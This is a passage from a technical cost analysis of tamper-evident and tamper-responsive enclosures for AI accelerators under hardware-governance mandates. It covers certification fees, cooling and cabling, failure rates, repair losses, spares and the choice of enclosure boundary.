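| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | $16,000 | $3,000 |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | $17,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | A strong casing that erases keys when someone opens a cover | $17,500 | $4,000 |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction | $19,000 | $4,000 |

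The maker would aim for the physical requirements of Level 2 with an enclosure that has seals, and of Level 3 or 4 with a tamper-responsive one. The laboratory also tests the device's cryptography, software, user authentication and self-tests, and the device's overall level is the lowest it achieves in any area. The maker therefore can't get an empty casing certified and would have to submit the enclosure together with the guarantee processor. An important change to the processor's software could then require another review even if the casing stayed the same.

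A FIPS certificate would also not cover everything a mandate needs. The tests check that a device erases its keys, but not that it permanently disables an AI accelerator or that the guarantee processor counts computations correctly. A regulator would have to pay somebody to develop further tests.

The PCI Security Standards Council runs the card industry's own scheme for payment terminals. A terminal that accepts PINs has to detect tampering, then erase its secret data and stop working. Laboratories try to defeat these protections and rate the difficulty of each attack with a points system.

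ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out a related method in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), its guidance covering HSMs and payment terminals. Evaluators award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, sample devices and equipment that an attack requires. They score devising the attack separately from repeating it on another device with written instructions, then add the two scores. A higher total means the attack is more difficult and the device more secure.

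This method could overrate an AI enclosure, because it treats sample devices as hard to obtain. Needing five to ten working samples to devise an attack adds 16 points to the score, while the maximum scores for time, expertise and inside knowledge at that stage total only 13. Someone who steals payment terminals may struggle to get ten identical ones, but the owner of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators can sacrifice ten, or 0.1% of its stock. A scheme for AI hardware would need to give samples much less weight, and an enclosure that passed the existing tests might then fail.

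### What certification costs

NIST's own charges are small. A maker that paid the Level 4 fee, the extra fee for a difficult review and both fees for a separate assessment of the device's random-number source would pay $30,000, or $3 per unit over 10,000 units and three cents per unit over a million. The basic Level 4 fee has nearly doubled since 2019, when it was $10,000.

The laboratory probably charges more, since its staff run the tests and discuss the results with the maker, but there appears to be no reliable public figure. If testing cost $500,000 (an assumed figure), it would add $50 per unit over 10,000 units and 50 cents per unit over a million.

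Yubico's prices give a rough idea of how much more customers pay for a certified device. The company listed a small USB security module with FIPS validation at $950 in August 2026 (Yubico, *YubiHSM 2 FIPS v2.2*) and a version without validation at $650 in April 2025 (Yubico, *YubiHSM 2 v2.4*). Certification may not explain the whole $300 difference, because the versions and dates differ. The difference also reflects what customers will pay, so it may be well above Yubico's certification cost per unit.

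Certification is also a recurring expense. NIST moved *Certificate #4079*, for a Level 4 module from IBM, to its historical list because it had expired. Izenpe gives a similar reason for its tender. The certificates for its existing HSMs, issued under the previous version of the standard, move to legacy status in September 2026, and the company argues that the HSMs will then no longer count as approved for sensitive operations.

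An AI accelerator used for about three years might need only one certificate, but a chip in a vehicle or factory could stay in use for ten years or more. If a mandate required a valid certificate throughout that time, the owner might have to replace hardware that still worked, or the maker might have to pay for a new assessment of a product it no longer sold. A mandate could avoid this by requiring a valid certificate only when the chip is sold.

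### How much design work an enclosure needs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. Engineers would study how data centres maintain their hardware, choose among seals, locks and cameras, and test the result under realistic conditions, ideally with outside specialists trying to break it. Petrie and Aarne want a solution operators could deploy within one to three years, so they advise against relying on unproven technology.

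At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the work would cost $0.6 million to $3 million, excluding factory equipment and certification. A tamper-responsive enclosure able to withstand a hostile state would require more research, and Petrie and Aarne suggest making it a separate project.

The enclosure is one of four projects in the $10 million to $100 million flexHEG programme. The others are a trustworthy guarantee processor, a system for recording accelerators' computations, and software to check those records against agreed rules. The labour estimates for all four projects total roughly 42 to 92 person-years, and the enclosure accounts for 5% to 11% of that. Using the full programme budget as F would therefore greatly overstate the enclosure's cost.

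Other buyers may pay for some of the development. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware anyway, to protect their AI models from theft. A government could also fund the design and let any manufacturer use it. The public would then pay for it, but the design cost would not raise the price of each accelerator.

### The effect of production volume

The following example assumes that F is $20 million. This is well above the labour estimate for tamper evidence, so it leaves room for factory equipment, laboratory tests and the harder work on tamper response.

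| Units sold | Fixed cost per unit (F/N) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 |
| 1 million | $20 |
| 10 million | $2 |

The fixed cost alone is 5% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator at 10,000 units and 0.05% at a million. At 5%, it uses up the whole budget that Petrie and Aarne suggest for hardware that has to satisfy regulations. If the fixed cost F were $3 million, it would add $300 per unit at 10,000 units and $3 at a million.

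Volume also determines whether parts and assembly or fixed costs make up more of an enclosure's unit cost. The two are equal at about 247,000 units for the mesh-level enclosure, which costs $81 for parts and assembly, and at about 84,000 units for the tamper-responsive one, which costs $238. Below those volumes, fixed costs are larger, so the maker would save more by simplifying the design or sharing it with another manufacturer than by finding a cheaper mesh.

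### The cost of having many designs

Cheap chips can sell in the millions, but this gives them less of an advantage than the table suggests, because N is the number of units that share one enclosure design, and cheap hardware comes in many designs. Several companies may build graphics cards around the same chip, each with its own circuit board and cooler. Makers of cameras and robots often solder an edge chip onto their own boards, so one chip can end up in hundreds of products with different shapes.

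Suppose that a manufacturer or industry group spends S on work that all the designs share, and each of M designs then needs a further D for adaptation and certification. The fixed cost per unit is

F/N = (S + M × D) / N

where N is now the total number of units across all the designs. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Case | Units | Designs | Shared cost | Cost per design | Fixed cost per unit |
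|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flagship design | 1 million | 1 | – | $20 million | $20 |
| Cheap products, each with its own enclosure | 10 million | 200 | – | $20 million | $400 |
| Cheap products, adapted from a common design | 10 million | 200 | $20 million | $500,000 | $12 |
| Cheap products, nearly identical enclosures | 10 million | 200 | $20 million | $50,000 | $3 |

In the second case, each design sells 50,000 units on average. If the accelerator cost $400, one design would bring in $20 million in revenue, the same as the cost of developing its enclosure. No maker would go ahead on those terms. More realistically, makers would adapt a common design, stop selling the product or move to a country without the mandate.

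Average costs also understate the burden on products that sell in small numbers. In the third case, a design that sells 500,000 units costs $3 per unit, made up of $2 for its share of the common work and $1 for its own adaptation. For a design that sells 5,000 units, the adaptation costs $100 per unit and the total is $102. That is more than 25% of the price of a $400 accelerator, excluding the seals themselves. Requiring a certificate for every design would therefore favour large manufacturers and could reduce the choice of specialised hardware, even if the average cost looked acceptable.

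Frequent new models make fixed costs harder to spread, because a manufacturer has to recover the fixed cost of an enclosure shaped around a particular board before the next board replaces it. If the same enclosure fits two generations that sell equally well, the fixed cost per unit halves.

### What a standard format would save

A standard format could turn many small production runs into one large one. Petrie and Aarne note that an enclosure would be easier to deploy if it matched the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack. Their example is MGX, an open rack standard used by NVL72, Nvidia's system of 72 linked GPUs. Manufacturers could share the casing, the mesh layout, the monitoring circuit, the factory equipment and much of the test evidence. A standard board for edge accelerators would allow the same sharing among makers of cameras and robots, although they would have less freedom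 over the shape of their products.

Certification rules already let makers share some certification work between designs. If a maker changes only the physical enclosure of a certified module, NIST charges $2,500, compared with $17,000 or more for a full submission at Levels 2 to 4. The laboratory would still have to test the new enclosure, but wouldn't have to repeat its work on the guarantee processor. A regulator could go further and certify a family of enclosures within set limits on size and the number of connections.

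Matching the outer dimensions may not be enough. Petrie and Aarne point out that air-cooled trays are taller than liquid-cooled ones, so a single rack standard could still need at least two enclosures. Manufacturers also depart from standards. Nvidia's server-management module for the NVL72 mostly follows an existing standard, including its electrical connections, but is 10% smaller to save space. A rigid cover made for the standard size would not fit it properly. An enclosure standard would also have to specify the positions of cables and cooling openings, and accelerator designers would have to follow it for several generations.

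Sharing a design also helps attackers, because they can reuse a successful method on every device with the same enclosure. Working out that method is often the expensive part of an attack. With 200 separate designs, a successful attack on one might reveal little about the others. Makers could limit this risk by varying the mesh layout between devices, as IBM did, while keeping the casing and monitoring circuit the same. They would then have to show the laboratory that every permitted layout gives the same protection.

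## Adding the cost of cooling, cabling and lost repairs

In the parts list, a tamper-responsive enclosure came to $238, or 0.6% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator. That list was for a card with ordinary cooling and a few protected openings. A flagship accelerator gives off far more heat and has far more connections, and its owner loses more when a fault occurs inside a casing that nobody may open.

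### Getting the heat out

Petrie and Aarne give a maximum of 1,200 W for one Nvidia B200 chip, and newer flagship chips may produce more heat. The table compares this with an inference card at an assumed 75 W, about what a plug-in slot can supply without a separate power cable, and an edge module at an assumed 10 W. The casings are the three sizes used earlier. The last column gives the airflow needed to remove the heat if the air warms by 15 °C.

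| Hardware | Heat | Casing surface | Heat per cm² of casing | Air needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship accelerator | 1,200 W | 900 cm² | 1.3 W | 66 litres |
| Inference card | 75 W | 334 cm² | 0.22 W | 4 litres |
| Edge module | 10 W | 94 cm² | 0.11 W | 0.6 litres |

An edge module could release its heat through its casing. An IBM patent application by Fisher, Long and colleagues (2018), *Tamper-Respondent Assembly with Vent Structure*, describes a metal cover that doubles as a heatsink and is lined with a flexible security mesh. This works less well for a flagship, which must shed about twelve times as much heat per square centimetre.

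A designer could instead place the protective layer directly between the chip and its cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. All the cooling equipment would then stay outside, where technicians can reach it. But the layer would have to carry the chip's entire heat across a small area. The temperature difference across it is

ΔT = Q × L / (k × A)

where Q is the heat in watts, L the thickness of the layer, k the thermal conductivity of its material and A the area. Fisher and colleagues' thinner mesh consists of four plastic films with a total thickness of 0.25 mm or less, and k for plastic is roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree. The B200 has 1,600 mm² of silicon, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of AI clusters built from second-hand GPUs. At 1,200 W, the difference across 0.25 mm of plastic would be about 940 °C, which no chip could survive. The same thickness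 of silicon would add only about 1 °C. A boundary under the cold plate therefore needs a mesh built on a material that conducts heat very well, and the parts list doesn't include one.

The alternative is a larger boundary around both the chip and its cooling equipment, which air or liquid would have to cross. Air needs a large opening. If 66 litres a second passed through an opening 11 cm wide and 4 cm high, the air would move at 15 metres per second. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. The foam would restrict the airflow, so the fans would need more power. An extra 50 W of fan power over three years costs about $131 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, more than half the price of the $238 enclosure.

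Fisher and colleagues use a winding path on a much smaller scale, in a vent that only equalises air pressure. The vent has turns sharper than 90° and can include false dead ends, which make it hard to push a tool through. The same turns would obstruct the flow in a cooling duct.

Liquid cooling makes a flagship easier to enclose. If the water warms by 10 °C, about 1.7 litres a minute will remove 1,200 W, which fits easily through a pipe 1 cm wide. Each pipe needs a hole of less than 1 cm², compared with 44 cm² for each air opening. An attacker might still drain the coolant and push a probe along the pipe. Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer inside the pipe that lets liquid through, but it could clog and leave the accelerator without cooling.

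A closed loop avoids this gap. Coolant circulates inside the enclosure and passes its heat to the data centre's coolant through a heat exchanger in the wall, so no open path leads from the outside to the chip. This design adds the most parts, because it needs both the exchanger and a pump. The exchanger also adds thermal resistance. At an assumed 0.005 °C per watt, the chip would run 6 °C hotter unless the data centre supplied cooler water. The pump could also wear out where technicians can't reach it.

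If poorer cooling slows the chip, the loss grows with the accelerator's price and belongs in h. A permanent 1% slowdown on a $40,000 accelerator wastes $400 of hardware, more than the $238 enclosure costs.

### Getting power and data through the wall

An enclosure with no openings would be easier to protect, but an accelerator needs power and a data connection to other machines. Supplying 1,200 W takes 100 amps at 12 volts but only 25 amps at 48 volts, which allows thinner conductors. An attacker could use the power connection to disturb the voltage inside, as in the firmware attack described earlier, so the enclosure needs voltage sensors or filters behind its wall.

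Data connections take up more room. *DumpsterCluster* lists a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second between B200s. Assuming one pair of wires carries 200 gigabits per second in one direction, each accelerator needs 72 pairs for this traffic alone. A standard plug-in card with 16 data lanes needs 32 pairs. An edge module may need only a power cable and a network cable.

Fisher and colleagues describe two ways to take wires through a mesh. In the older one, the mesh wraps around a metal box, and a flat cable leaves between two overlapping edges. In the newer one, the signal lines run inside the circuit board between two layers of mesh, then turn upwards into the protected space. Metal layers above and below the lines allow fast signals. The cover needs no cable hole, but the board needs extra layers and the monitoring circuit has to cover more zones. Their example has 68 separately monitored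 zones in the board alone. The accelerator's manufacturer would have to design such a board from the start, so this method wouldn't suit an enclosure retrofitted to existing hardware.

The extra mesh costs little. If a connector 10 cm long needs a 2 cm overlap on each side, the overlap takes 40 cm² of mesh, or $4 at the price assumed for the finer type. The board layers and a second set of connectors at the wall are likely to cost more.

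The following costs are assumptions for a liquid-cooled flagship: $60 for connectors, $50 for extra board layers and $40 for two screened pipe fittings. They replace the $20 the parts list allowed for protected openings and raise V from $238 to $368. A closed loop replaces the $40 for screened fittings with $150 for a heat exchanger and pump, which raises V to $478, still only 1.2% of $40,000. If the connectors, board layers and closed loop all cost three times as much, V would be $998, or 2.5%.

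Data that leave the enclosure may also need encryption, because the owner could otherwise read or alter them in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all traffic on the fast links between GPUs would take about 3% of the computing power of an H100, an earlier Nvidia flagship, and that encrypting only the slower traffic to the rest of the server would take about 0.5%. On a $40,000 accelerator, 3% is $1,200, more than twice the cost of the closed-loop enclosure. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the loss. Petrie and Aarne also suggest authenticating a random sample of the data, which would take much less computing power but give less protection.

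### Which faults require opening the enclosure

Faults are common in AI clusters, but most can be fixed without touching the accelerator. *DumpsterCluster* reports 58 incidents in a year of running 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s. Resets cleared 50 of them, and the other eight required replacing one GPU, five CPUs and two network cards. If every GPU had been in its own enclosure, at most one of the 58 incidents would have required opening an enclosure.

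One failed GPU out of 128 is a yearly rate of 0.8%. With only one failure, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4%. The team had also stress-tested the GPUs beforehand, which probably removed some that would have failed.

The number of incidents inside the enclosure depends on which parts it covers. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a promising place for the guarantee processor. If the enclosure had included the network cards, three of the 58 incidents would have occurred inside it.

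Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a newer cluster of 504 B200s in South Korea. Over 55 days in 2025, the operators recorded 17 failures. Ten produced error codes that normally call for restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. All three are possible with the enclosure closed, if its designer allows for them. But a reset doesn't always cure the underlying fault, and one server failed three times in six weeks.

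Lablup also describes a GPU that the operators replaced after the server stopped recognising it. Its memory had moved data from 254 faulty rows to spare ones, at an increasing pace, without reporting a serious error. One replacement among 504 GPUs in 55 days is a rate of 1.3% a year. The true rate may be higher because Lablup doesn't give a full count of replacements.

Meta's data come from a much larger system, a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in that job. Assuming eight GPUs per server, this is about 10.5 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and heat contacts caused 32% of them, or about 3.3 a year per 100 GPUs. Devices attached through the servers' PCIe connections caused another 18%.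 Some of these devices were GPUs and others were storage drives, so counting all of them gives an upper figure of 5.2 a year for GPU faults.

These figures count interruptions, not broken GPUs, and one faulty server can cause several interruptions. For example, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. The share of GPUs that needed replacement was therefore probably lower than the interruption rate suggests.

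Other published figures are harder to use. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, cites a ByteDance study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the programs could resolve 73%. The remaining failures include some that only needed a reset, so neither study gives a replacement rate. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rate of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor, but doesn't specify what IBM counted. The annual rate per GPU would be 24–60% if IBM counted single GPUs, and at most 3–7.5% if it counted servers with eight GPUs each.

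Some faults occur well outside any likely enclosure. Alibaba found that 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches fail each month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is about 0.7% a year. A technician can often replace a cable without going near the accelerator.

The data from the V100 cluster, Lablup and Meta are consistent with a yearly rate of 1–5% for lasting faults in the accelerator itself. The rate could change with each generation. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as the older A100s, which had less memory. But newer chips are better at confining such an error to one program, so more errors don't necessarily mean more replacements.

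### From a fault rate to a share of the price

For one accelerator in one enclosure, the loss from repairs that the enclosure prevents is

h = f × T × s

where f is the yearly rate of faults that require opening the enclosure, T the number of years in service and s the share of the accelerator's price that the owner loses each time. When several accelerators share an enclosure, one fault can put all of them out of use, and the formula needs another term.

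If f is 3%, the accelerator stays in service for four years and each fault costs half the accelerator's price, then h is 3% × 4 × 50% = 6%. On a $40,000 accelerator, this is $2,400, about ten times the cost of the $238 enclosure. It exceeds the 5% budget before the owner pays for any parts, and a cheaper mesh or a larger production run would not reduce it.

Setting s at 50% assumes that an accelerator loses its value evenly over four years and that faults are equally likely at any time, so half the value remains on average when a fault occurs. A fault costs more the earlier it happens. The price of a used V100 fell from about $215 to $50–60 in two years, according to *DumpsterCluster*, so scrapping a very old accelerator costs its owner little. If the accelerator stayed in service for three years instead of four, h would be 4.5%.

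For a flagship, 6% is probably too high, because f should include only the faults that a repair would have fixed. A flagship's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so a data-centre technician can't replace it separately. If it fails, the owner needs a new accelerator with or without an enclosure. The enclosure causes a loss only when it prevents a repair that would have saved the accelerator, such as replacing a damaged connector, a voltage regulator or a leaking cold plate. None of these studies reports how many of the faults were repairable.

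The table shows how much this matters. All four cases assume four years in service and a loss of half the price.

| Case | Yearly rate (f) | h | Loss on a $40,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU replacements in the V100 cluster | 0.8% | 1.6% | $640 |
| Assumed rate | 3% | 6% | $2,400 |
| Assumed rate, if repair could fix one fault in four | 0.75% | 1.5% | $600 |
| Meta's GPU and PCIe interruptions, if each meant a lost accelerator | 5.2% | 10.4% | $4,160 |

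Even the lowest loss exceeds the $478 cost of parts and assembly with a closed cooling loop. Any permanent slowdown or computing power used for encryption would add to h. If lost repairs were 1.5%, the slowdown 1% and encryption 3%, h would be 5.5%. The common assumption that an enclosure is cheap on a flagship chip is therefore reasonable for the parts, but the full cost also depends on repairs and performance.

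### Repairing, resealing and keeping spares

The owner could avoid most of the repair loss if an inspector watched the repair and resealed the enclosure. At an annual fault rate of 3%, about 12 of every 100 accelerators need a repair within four years. If each supervised repair cost $1,000 (assumed to cover the inspector, the technician and a new enclosure), the average cost would be $120 per accelerator. For a $40,000 accelerator, that is 0.3% of the price instead of 6%.

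Supervised repair doesn't reduce losses on cheap hardware. An owner would scrap a $400 accelerator rather than spend $1,000 to repair it, so h would stay at 6%. If half the value remains on average, a $1,000 repair makes sense only for accelerators that originally cost more than $2,000. Owners of expensive hardware benefit because they pay a fixed sum for the repair instead of losing an amount that grows with the hardware's price.

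The method of tamper detection determines how hard resealing is. With ordinary seals, the technician cuts the old ones and the inspector attaches and photographs new ones, which cost $10 under the earlier assumptions. A mesh set in resin is much harder to open without ruining it, so the accelerator may have to go back to a factory for a new mesh. A cover that generates a key would need a new measurement and a new key after a repair.

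A self-disabling enclosure would also need an authorised way to switch off the alarm, and an attacker could try to steal or misuse that authorisation. The inspector has to watch the accelerator while it is open and check every new part, since a repair would be an ideal opportunity to alter the hardware. For security reasons, Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody could open once they are closed.

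Spare accelerators let a data centre keep working while faulty ones wait for repair, and many operators already need them. In the South Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers were spares. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied an American university's supercomputer and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. In the paper's example, this would cost more than $1 million a month. Only spares beyond those operators would need anyway count as a cost of the enclosure.

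Spares make supervised repair cheaper because the inspector can handle many faults in one visit, but they don't reduce the number of accelerators that owners have to scrap. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators and a 3% annual fault rate would have about 75 faults every three months. If a quarterly visit cost $15,000, inspection would cost $200 per repair. Each faulty accelerator would wait six weeks on average, or about 3% of a four-year service life. Since 12% of the accelerators would need a repair over those four years, the lost time would add about 0.4% to h.

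A designer can also reduce f by putting the most failure-prone parts outside the boundary. Fans, power supplies, storage drives and pumps can often go there, although the closed cooling loop needs a pump inside. Moving the network card out would also spare the owner some repairs, but the card has to stay inside if it contains the guarantee processor.

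## Deciding how many chips to put in one enclosure

The estimates so far are for enclosures that each hold one accelerator, which Petrie and colleagues also treat as the standard arrangement. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure could surround a single chip, an accelerator's circuit board, several accelerators in a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. A larger enclosure spreads some costs over more chips, but it makes repairs harder and gives an attacker more to gain from one break-in.

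### What stays inside the boundary

A manufacturer could add a chip-sized enclosure early in the supply chain, and Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker would need advanced equipment, such as a focused ion beam, to alter the chip's logic. But most of the data would then cross the enclosure's boundary and need encryption. They roughly estimate that if the memory sits outside, encrypting all its traffic would take about 11% of an H100's computing power. That share of a $40,000 accelerator is worth $4,400. An enclosure around a flagship accelerator's whole package, which includes the memory, avoids this loss. The fast links to other accelerators still cross the boundary, and encrypting them takes the 3% estimated earlier, worth $1,200.

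With a tray or rack enclosure, much of the traffic between accelerators stays inside and needs no encryption. This advantage may shrink as manufacturers build encryption into their hardware. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Built-in encryption would make smaller enclosures cheaper to run, provided the owner can't obtain the keys.

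Petrie and Aarne also expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already calls for shielded rack enclosures around systems that run the AI models it protects. The shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out but does not detect tampering by the owner.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a post from an American AI research institute, estimates that the parts needed to protect a whole cluster would cost less than 1% of the cluster's cost. The design combines cheap enclosures with sensors, jamming, unannounced inspections and guards. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and the design aims to limit secret communication with the outside, which is easier than protecting every chip against its owner.

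### The cost of parts for 1, 8 and 72 chips

When n chips share an enclosure, the cost of parts and assembly per chip is

V = (S + c × A) / n + k

where S covers the items that the maker pays for once per enclosure, such as the battery, the sensors and most of the assembly. A is the covered surface, c the cost per square centimetre and k the cost of anything each chip needs for itself. The $238 for a single tamper-responsive casing breaks down into $100 for shared items, $128 for the surface and $10 for the circuit that disables the accelerator. The $128 includes one monitoring circuit at $20.

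The example below assumes one monitoring circuit for every 900 cm² or part of it. It also assumes that the shared items rise to $400 for eight chips and $2,000 for 72, because a larger enclosure needs a bigger battery, more openings and more labour. The eight-chip server is a real machine with eight Nvidia B200s and measures 93 × 45 × 35 cm. Exxact, a computer seller, listed it at $335,087.50 in September 2025, or about $41,900 per GPU including the rest of the machine. The other two large casings have assumed dimensions of 60 × 45 × 10 cm for the board and 220 × 120 × 60 cm for the rack.

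| Enclosure | Surface per chip | Shared items | Surface cost | Disabling circuit | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 900 cm² | $100 | $128 | $10 | $238 |
| Board with 8 accelerators | 938 cm² | $50 | $135 | $10 | $195 |
| Whole server with 8 accelerators | 2,260 cm² | $50 | $324 | $10 | $384 |
| Rack with 72 accelerators | 1,300 cm² | $28 | $185 | $10 | $223 |

Sharing an enclosure reduces the cost of the battery and similar items from $100 per chip to $28. But a casing around a whole server also has to cover processors, fans and power supplies, and the extra surface can cancel that saving. All four totals are between 0.5% and 1% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator, so the cost of parts is a weak reason to prefer one boundary over another. It matters more for a $1,000 chip, where enclosing an eight-chip board instead of each chip separately would save 4.3% of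 the price.

Sharing an enclosure lowers the design and certification cost per chip only if the larger enclosure lets one design cover more chips, for instance because one rack enclosure fits several models of accelerator. A maker that covers a million chips with one design spends the same F on design and certification whether it builds a million small enclosures or 125,000 large ones.

### The chance of a failure inside

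If a chip has a probability p of failing in a given year, it survives the year with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, all n chips survive with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each chip has a 3% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 22% for eight chips and 89% for 72. A rack of 72 would have about two failures a year, with the first after five or six months on average.

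Real failures are not fully independent. Some servers fail repeatedly, as one did in the South Korean cluster, so more of the others get through the year without a failure. But a coolant leak or a faulty power supply can stop many chips at once.

Sharing an enclosure also changes which failures add to its cost. With single casings, only repairable failures do. In a shared enclosure, someone has to open the casing even to replace an unrepairable chip, so every lasting failure counts. If one failure in four is repairable, a 3% failure rate means a relevant rate of 0.75% for single casings and 3% for shared ones.

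The worst case is an enclosure that nobody may open and in which one failure stops every chip. If the hardware loses its value evenly over T years, the expected loss as a share of its price is

1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x, with x = n × p × T

At a 3% annual chip failure rate, the loss over four years is 6% for an enclosure with one chip, 36% with eight and 88% with 72. No saving on parts could make up for the added loss. Owners of shared enclosures therefore need either supervised repairs or a system that keeps running with failed chips inside.

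### Sealing spare chips inside

Over-provisioning means installing more chips than the owner needs, so that the system still works after several have failed. Petrie and Aarne point out that solid-state drives already contain spare memory for this reason. At a yearly failure rate of 3%, a sealed rack of 72 chips would lose about eight in four years. Eight spares would be enough only 55% of the time. For 95% confidence, 13 of the 72 chips (18%) would have to be spares. A board of eight chips would need two spares (25%) for almost the same confidence. Larger groups need proportionally fewer spares because the share of chips that fail is more predictable.

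These figures assume that the workload needs a fixed number of chips throughout. If the software can use however many chips still work, the spares do useful work from the first day, and the average loss of capacity over four years is about 6%. The enclosure causes only part of this loss, since the owner of an open rack would also have to buy replacements for chips beyond repair.

Groq, which designs inference chips, offered a rack that it said had eight servers with 64 interconnected cards, plus one redundant server to reduce unexpected downtime. If such a rack were sealed, each card had a 3% chance of failing per year, and each failed card put its whole server out of use, there would be a 61% chance of losing at least two of the nine servers within a year. Keeping spares as whole servers is wasteful because one dead card idles seven working ones.

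The network also affects how well spares work. Petrie and Aarne consider over-provisioning simpler in a system such as NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches. If one GPU dies, the others can still reach each other, and a spare anywhere in the rack can take over its work. In a grid, such as the one Google uses for its TPU accelerators, each chip also passes on traffic for its neighbours, so a dead chip interrupts other chips' routes. A spare at the edge can't simply replace a chip in the middle, because it has different neighbours.

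Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack with 256 inference chips, has a similar difficulty. Each chip acts as both a processor and a router, ServeTheHome reports from the Hot Chips conference. Nvidia says the software schedules all 256 chips in advance, down to the clock cycle. If a chip failed, the software would presumably have to make a new schedule that avoids it. At a 3% annual failure rate, a rack of this size would almost certainly have at least one failure every year.

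### What an attacker gains from one break-in

Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who defeats a shared enclosure gains access to several GPUs at once, and that a larger surface leaves more room for flaws. They find it hard to estimate what breaking into one device would cost a state, so the $1 million used here is only an illustration. At that cost per break-in, the attacker would pay $1 million per accelerator if each had its own enclosure, $125,000 if eight shared one, and about $14,000 if 72 did. With 72, breaking in could therefore be cheaper than buying an unmonitored accelerator for $40,000.

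A rack enclosure may therefore need a finer mesh or more sensors than a single casing, which would offset some of the savings from sharing. Another option is to put the most sensitive chip in its own small, strong enclosure inside the larger one. Petrie and Aarne favour this layering because the outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools close to the inner one.

### A server with 32 chips

Tenstorrent's Galaxy Blackhole server shows how these costs compare on hardware with many modest chips. Tenstorrent's *Run Anything, Fast* gives a list price of $160,000 for the server, which has 32 Blackhole chips. This works out to $5,000 per chip, including a share of the host processor, memory and power supplies, although Tenstorrent's launch announcement gave a starting price of $110,000 for the server. Tenstorrent's user guide (2026) describes four trays of eight chips, with each chip using 350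 W.

The comparison uses the earlier assumptions about parts. Each chip and its memory would need a casing of 15 × 15 × 5 cm, and each tray one of 43 × 60 × 5 cm. A casing around the whole server would measure 48 × 26 × 93 cm and include $1,000 of shared items. If 3% of chips fail each year, the server would have about 3.8 chip failures in four years. Each supervised repair costs $760 for the inspector and technician, which is the earlier $1,000 minus a $238 enclosure. The last two columns show the total with repairs, but without the replacement chips, as a share of the $160,000 price.

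| Boundary | Enclosures per server | Parts and assembly | Share of price | With repairs, casing reusable | With repairs, new casing each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip | 32 | $7,040 | 4.4% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Each tray | 4 | $5,460 | 3.4% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Whole server | 1 | $3,670 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 12.9% |

The whole-server enclosure is the cheapest if technicians can open and reseal it, and the most expensive if every repair destroys it, in which case each opening would cost about $4,400. A chip that fails halfway through its service life is worth only $2,500, so the owner would save money by leaving it unrepaired, provided the other 31 chips kept working. That would reduce the total cost from 12.9% to about 8%. Large enclosures therefore suit methods that allow resealing, such as radio sensing or bolted mesh panels, better than a mesh set in resin.

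Ease of servicing is a reason to enclose each tray rather than the whole server. Tenstorrent recommends changing only fans, power supplies and storage drives while the server is running, and owners have to shut it down and disconnect it for other work. Tray enclosures could leave all of these parts outside, whereas a server enclosure would put ten fans and four power supplies behind the seal. Software can also reset a single tray without anyone opening it. However, each tray has 14 fast network ports, and all of their connections would have to pass through the enclosure. Enclosing each chip might not make replacement any easier, because the chips are probably soldered to the tray.

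The chips connect directly to each other, without a switch, in either a grid or a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges are also connected. Suppose there are four rows of eight chips, and the software needs a complete rectangle. In a plain grid, if a chip near the middle dies, the largest rectangle left has only 16 chips. In a torus, the software could drop the dead chip's column of four and use the other 28, because the columns on either side are still connected around the edge. A torus would therefore make it much more practical to leave a dead chip inside a sealed casing.

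### Price per chip or price per board

An enclosure's cost share should be calculated from the price of all the hardware it protects. In the example, one tray enclosure costs about $1,360 and protects eight chips. The tray accounts for $40,000 of the server's price, so the enclosure's cost share is 3.4%. Using the $5,000 price per chip instead would wrongly give 27%.

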